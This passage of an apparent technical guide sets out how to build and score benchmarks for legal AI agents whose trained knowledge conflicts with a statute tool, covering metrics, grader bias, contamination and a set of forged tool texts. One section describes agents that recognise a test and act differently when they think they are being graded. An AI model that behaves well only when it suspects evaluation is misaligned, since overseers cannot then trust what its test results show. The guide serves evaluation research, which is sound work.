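The builder has to repeat this step for every model. A model with a training cutoff in mid-2024 is probably wrong about section 574b, while one trained through 2025 may be right, so the same question tests different things in the two models.

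### Crossing the answer with the tool's report

A simulated tool then returns a stored reply to each question. The reply is right, is wrong or doesn't answer the question, which gives six groups. The table shows these groups for the tenant who emailed on 20 February 2025.

| Model alone | Tool | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A newer model receives the current text | Answer without a warning |
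| Right | Wrong | A newer model receives the 2021 translation | Check the Gazette and keep the answer |
| Right | Silent | A newer model's search fails | Answer, and mention that no source confirmed it |
| Wrong | Right | A model from mid-2024 receives the current text | Change the answer and explain the old rule |
| Wrong | Wrong | A model from mid-2024 receives the 2021 translation | Notice the translation's age and look for later amendments |
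| Wrong | Silent | A model from mid-2024 has a failed search | Limit the answer to mid-2024, or withhold it |

A tool counts as silent if it fails or has no entry for the provision. A record that lists an amended provision as unchanged counts as wrong, not silent, because it gives the agent a definite status.

Testers should run every question with all three replies so they can compare the results question by question. Each run should use a new session, because otherwise the agent could learn during the test that its tool is often wrong.

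The builder also has to decide what a second lookup returns. If every source repeats the error, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agent can't find the correct text, and the best it can do is report its doubt. If the official gazette returns the correct text, the agent can resolve the conflict. The test needs both cases, with a different expected answer for each.

### Having a lawyer check the key

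Questions written by a language model need a lawyer's review. A lawyer and two law students reviewed the questions for Prior and colleagues and rejected more than half. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem when they first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, with labels drafted by an AI assistant. The answer key failed their quality checks, so they based their main results on internet standards instead.

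For each question, the lawyer should confirm that:

- the version matches the as-of date, including any transitional rules;
- the old and new rules lead to different answers, unless the item is a control;
- the facts determine a single answer;
- the tool's false reply really supports the wrong answer.

It is easy to forget to check that the "false" text rules out the right conclusion. If it doesn't, an agent that reads it carefully will seem to resist an error that wasn't there. Each entry should record the official source and the date of the check. A second lawyer who works from the facts without seeing the answer key can find mistakes that a reviewer reading a plausible answer would accept.

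### What to measure

| Measure | Items | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each of the six groups | Share of right answers, with withheld answers counted separately |
| Override rate | Model right, tool wrong | Share of final answers that contain the tool's false content |
| Retention rate | Model wrong, tool right | Share of final answers that keep the model's wrong answer |
| Disclosure rate | All real conflicts | Share of final answers that name both claims and their sources |
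| False alarm rate | All items without a real conflict | Share of final answers that report a conflict or cast doubt on the rule |
| Calibration error | All items, weighted by how common each group is in use | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
| Cost-weighted loss | All items, with the same weights | Average cost of the agent's mistakes |

The disclosure rate should cover both right and wrong answers, unlike Sun and colleagues' escalation measure. The false alarm rate identifies agents that doubt everything.

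Graders should also record why an agent objected to a source. In the record-gap test by Shah and colleagues, this made a large difference on the matched controls, which were correct answers that cited the new document. When given both texts but no record, Claude Opus 4.5 raised some objection to 19 of the 48 controls, but never objected that the document was out of date. In a legal test, an agent could reach the right outcome for the wrong legal reason, for example by accepting the tenant's email because the landlord supposedly agreed to it.

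Tao and Yin distinguish two ways an agent adopts false content, which can help the builder find where a failure starts. In blind compliance, the agent neither mentions a problem nor makes a relevant check. In validated adoption, it makes a new, relevant tool call and still gives the false answer. The fix for blind compliance is software that forces a second lookup. Validated adoption suggests that the second source is no better than the first or that the agent ignores it.

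### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 conflicts. The model is right in half of them, and the tool is right in the other half. The table compares three invented agents.

| Agent | Model right, tool wrong | Model wrong, tool right | Accuracy on the test | Accuracy if the tool is right in 95% of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 95% |
| Always keeps the model's answer | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 5% |
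| Weighs the two | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 75% | 88.5% |

An agent that always follows the tool and one that always ignores it get the same total on the test, although in use the first would be right 95% of the time and the second 5%. An agent that weighs the tool's report against its own knowledge scores 25 points higher than either on the test. In use, it would be right 88.5% of the time (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90%), which is 6.5 points below the agent that always follows the tool.

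If t is the share of conflicts in which the tool is right, the agent that always follows the tool has accuracy t, and the agent that weighs the tool's report against its own knowledge has accuracy 0.6 × (1 − t) + 0.9 × t. The two are equal when t is about 86%. The builder can find this threshold only if the results are reported separately for conflicts where the tool is right and conflicts where it is wrong, because the 60% and 90% can't be worked out from the 75% total.

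The builder can estimate t from the agent's logs by having a lawyer settle a random sample of real conflicts. If the tool was right in 95 of 100, the true share is probably between 89% and 98%. That whole range is above 86%, so always following the tool would give more correct answers.

It may still cost more. Using the losses defined earlier, L_r for acting on a wrong report and L_t for acting on a wrong trained answer, the average loss per conflict is:

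loss = (1 − t) × override rate × L_r + t × retention rate × L_t

This version assumes that the agent's only mistakes are overrides and retained wrong answers, and that nobody catches them. Builders can add a smaller loss for mistakes the agent flagged and another for needless warnings, as in the abstention cost score.

| Agent | L_r = €100, L_t = €100 | L_r = €1,000, L_t = €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | €5.00 | €50.00 |
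| Weighs the two | €11.50 | €29.50 |

The agent that weighs its own knowledge against the tool's report does less damage overall if accepting a wrong report is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The ratio seems likely to be that high for an agent that shares client records after a reported repeal, but it may not be for one that chooses between an email and a letter.

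The same weights matter for calibration. An agent that always follows its tool and states 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on conflicts that arise in use, where the tool is right 95% of the time, but its confidence would be 45 points too high on the balanced test, where the tool is right half the time. Correcting its confidence to fit the balanced test would make it far too doubtful in use.

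### The test mix

A test that copied real use would contain too few tool errors. If the tool is right in 95% of conflicts, a test of 200 conflicts would have about ten in which it is wrong, which is too few to estimate the override rate. The builder should therefore include far more tool errors than occur in practice and correct for this afterwards with the weights. One possible mix is:

| Group | Items | Margin of error for a rate near 50% |
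|---|---|---|
| Model right, tool wrong | 150 | ±8 points |
| Model wrong, tool right | 150 | ±8 points |
| Model wrong, tool wrong | 50 | ±14 points |
| Tool silent, model right | 50 | ±14 points |
| Tool silent, model wrong | 50 | ±14 points |
| Model and tool both right | 100 | ±10 points |
| Wording-only changes and earlier dates | 100 | ±10 points |

The margins are for 95% intervals and assume the items are independent. The two main conflict groups are largest because most design choices affect them in opposite directions. The last two rows measure false alarms, because in a test with only conflicts, an agent that warned the user every time would have a perfect disclosure rate.

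The builder needs more questions than the table suggests, because nobody knows in advance which ones the model will get wrong. GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the recent German amendments without tools. At that rate, the builder would need about 250 questions to get 150 wrong answers.

### How many items a difference needs

The builder may want to know whether a new prompt lowers the override rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision and estimating the variance from a pilot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses similar inputs for comparing two models. Its worked example aims to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate.

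With those error rates, and two versions of the agent that each answer the same questions once, the approximate number of questions is:

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and D is the share of questions on which one version is right and the other wrong. The table uses a D of 30%, an assumption that a pilot would have to confirm.

| Difference to detect | Questions in the group |
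|---|---|
| 20 points | about 50 |
| 10 points | about 230 |
| 5 points | about 930 |
| 3 points | about 2,600 |

These numbers apply to each group, not to the whole test. With 150 items per group, the builder can detect a difference of about 12 points. Yang and colleagues found that a "verify" instruction lowered adoption in web search by 5.4 points, and this test would often miss an effect that small.

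For small groups of questions, the builder can compare the two versions using only the questions on which they differ. If there are five of these and all favour the new version, the exact McNemar test gives about a 6% probability that a split this one-sided would arise by chance. Shah and colleagues note that getting below 5% requires at least six, all in the same direction. They also found that results changed depending on which questions were drawn.

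An agent's results also vary when it repeats a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95% power. Extra runs reduce this noise but do not show how the agent would handle other laws, so testing new amendments is usually more useful.

### A grader with outdated law

Most builders will use a language model to grade the answers, and it may have learned the old law too. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested what such graders do when the answer key contradicts their knowledge.

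The researchers took questions from four collections and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or a random person from another question. They kept only false references that conflicted with the grader's own knowledge. Each of 13 graders then received the question, the reference and an answer that either matched the reference or didn't. If the reference is Lehmann, the grader should mark an answer naming Lehmann as correct.

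The table shows how many percentage points the graders' accuracy fell, from the collection with the smallest fall to the one with the largest.

| Grader | Plausible false reference | Random false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4 to 22.0 | 27.1 to 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 1.4 to 19.1 | 13.0 to 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 0 to 3.5 | 1.9 to 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 2.8 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the reference. When the reference was plausible but false, it accepted between 60.5% and 79.9% of matching answers. When the replacement reference agreed with what a grader believed, the grader's accuracy hardly changed, so the graders understood the task and the conflict caused the errors.

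Prompts helped only partly. An explicit instruction to rely on the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss with random references on one collection from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible references but increased the losses with random references on three of the four collections. The graders resisted the reference less on fast-changing facts than on stable ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the graders know fast-changing facts less well.

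In a legal test, the reference is true and the grader's knowledge is outdated, but the grader faces the same contradiction between the two. The plausible references are closer to the legal case, since "signed letter" and "email" are both sensible answers. An old rule repeated on thousands of web pages may be harder to displace than a fast-changing fact, although Lee and colleagues did not test law.

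Suppose a grader accepts only 80% of the correct answers about recent amendments and rejects every wrong one. An agent that is right 90% of the time then scores 72%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 40%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. Since the grader's errors fall on questions where the agent had to give up the old rule, the test would understate the benefit of a good database.

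GPT-5's results suggest that a stronger grader avoids most of this, but the builder should still check the grader. The quickest way is to take 50 amendments, write one answer under the old rule and one under the new rule for each, and grade both against the new key. The builder then repeats the test with the old key and a date before the amendment. A reliable grader accepts only the answer that matches the key.

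Two changes to the grading may also help. Sun and colleagues show the grader only the agent's answer and the reference, so that it can't answer the question itself. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark of customs rules in Bangladesh, three graders answer fixed yes-or-no questions and a program computes the score. For the tenant, the questions could be "Does the answer treat the email as sufficient?" and "Does it give 1 January 2025 as the start date?"

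Automatic graders make other errors on legal answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automatic grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected about 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades for the written judgments in a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examiners' grades.

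Grading errors that differ between settings are worse than uniform strictness because they distort comparisons. The grader used by Prior and colleagues agreed less with a legal expert on answers written without tools or with web search (0.59 to 0.64) than on answers from date-filtered retrieval (0.73 to 0.81). A person should therefore grade a sample from every group and every version of the agent.

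### Models that have seen the test

A later model can still be tested if it has learned the amendments in the test, but the questions about them move from the "model wrong" groups to the "model right" groups, and the builder needs newer amendments to replace them. It is a problem if the training data contains the test's questions and answers, because the model may then repeat the answers without being able to handle any other conflict.

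Akarajaradwong and colleagues split their benchmark into three parts to guard against models having trained on the test cases. They published 498 cases, keep 500 secret for ranking models, and hold 672 in reserve in case the secret set leaks. The published files contain a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers filter them out of training data. For 13 models, scores on the public and secret sets differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10, so a model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on it.

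A builder who fine-tunes an agent on legal conflicts has to split training and test items by amendment rather than by question. If one tenant's email is in the training set and another's is in the test set, the agent can pass by remembering that section 574b now allows text form.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a client. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models recognise tests, notes that a model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it assumes its actions have no consequences. In a legal test, it might search for a planted error it would normally miss, or send an objection carelessly because it thinks the tenant isn't real.

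Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did.

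The builder can remove the obvious clues that a question is a test. The German benchmark's question begins with "Tenant M" and "Landlord V", like a law exam, while a real tenant would write a longer, less orderly message. The best test questions come from real users, with personal details removed. If the agent's reasoning is visible, the builder can also mark the runs in which the agent mentions a test and report results with and without them.

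### Tool errors that are too artificial

An agent's override rate depends on the errors the test builder plants. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from their altered search results, which is the right control for measuring how far a model trusts a consistent falsehood. However, real outdated sources often contain clues to their age. The 2021 translation of the German Civil Code states which amendments it covers, and the web copy of the non-compete rule showed when the site had last checked for updates. Removing such clues makes the task harder than it is in practice and prevents the test from measuring whether the agent uses them.

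Most of the wrong replies should therefore be real outdated texts, with their notices and dates intact. Forged texts belong in a separate set that measures resistance to an attacker. The builder should report results on the two sets separately, because forgery is much less of a concern for an agent whose only tool is an official database than for one that reads documents from the opposing side.

### When the law changes during the test's life

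The answer key to a legal test goes out of date as the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked their own earlier benchmark, which contains 3,729 questions on the Thai Civil and Commercial Code as it stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. A test of recent changes will probably go out of date faster, because its questions come from areas where legislatures are active.

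Putting an as-of date in every question prevents most of this. The builder should also keep what the agent sees the same in every test. Yang and colleagues set the answer key, the date in the prompt and the latest date for search results to 21 April 2026, so that models tested later would face the same situation. Stored tool replies serve the same purpose for a statute database.

Including a date in a test question doesn't protect its answer from retroactive changes in the law. A question about a Berlin flat in 2020 had one answer while the rent cap was in force and another after the Federal Constitutional Court declared the cap void in 2021, because a void law never had legal effect. Before each use of the test, software should check every cited provision against the amendment record and search for new court decisions, and a lawyer should review any changes.

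When a later amendment changes the answer to a test question, the builder can usually keep the question, because the old answer is still right for its date. Adding a copy with a later date and the new rule gives the test another pair.
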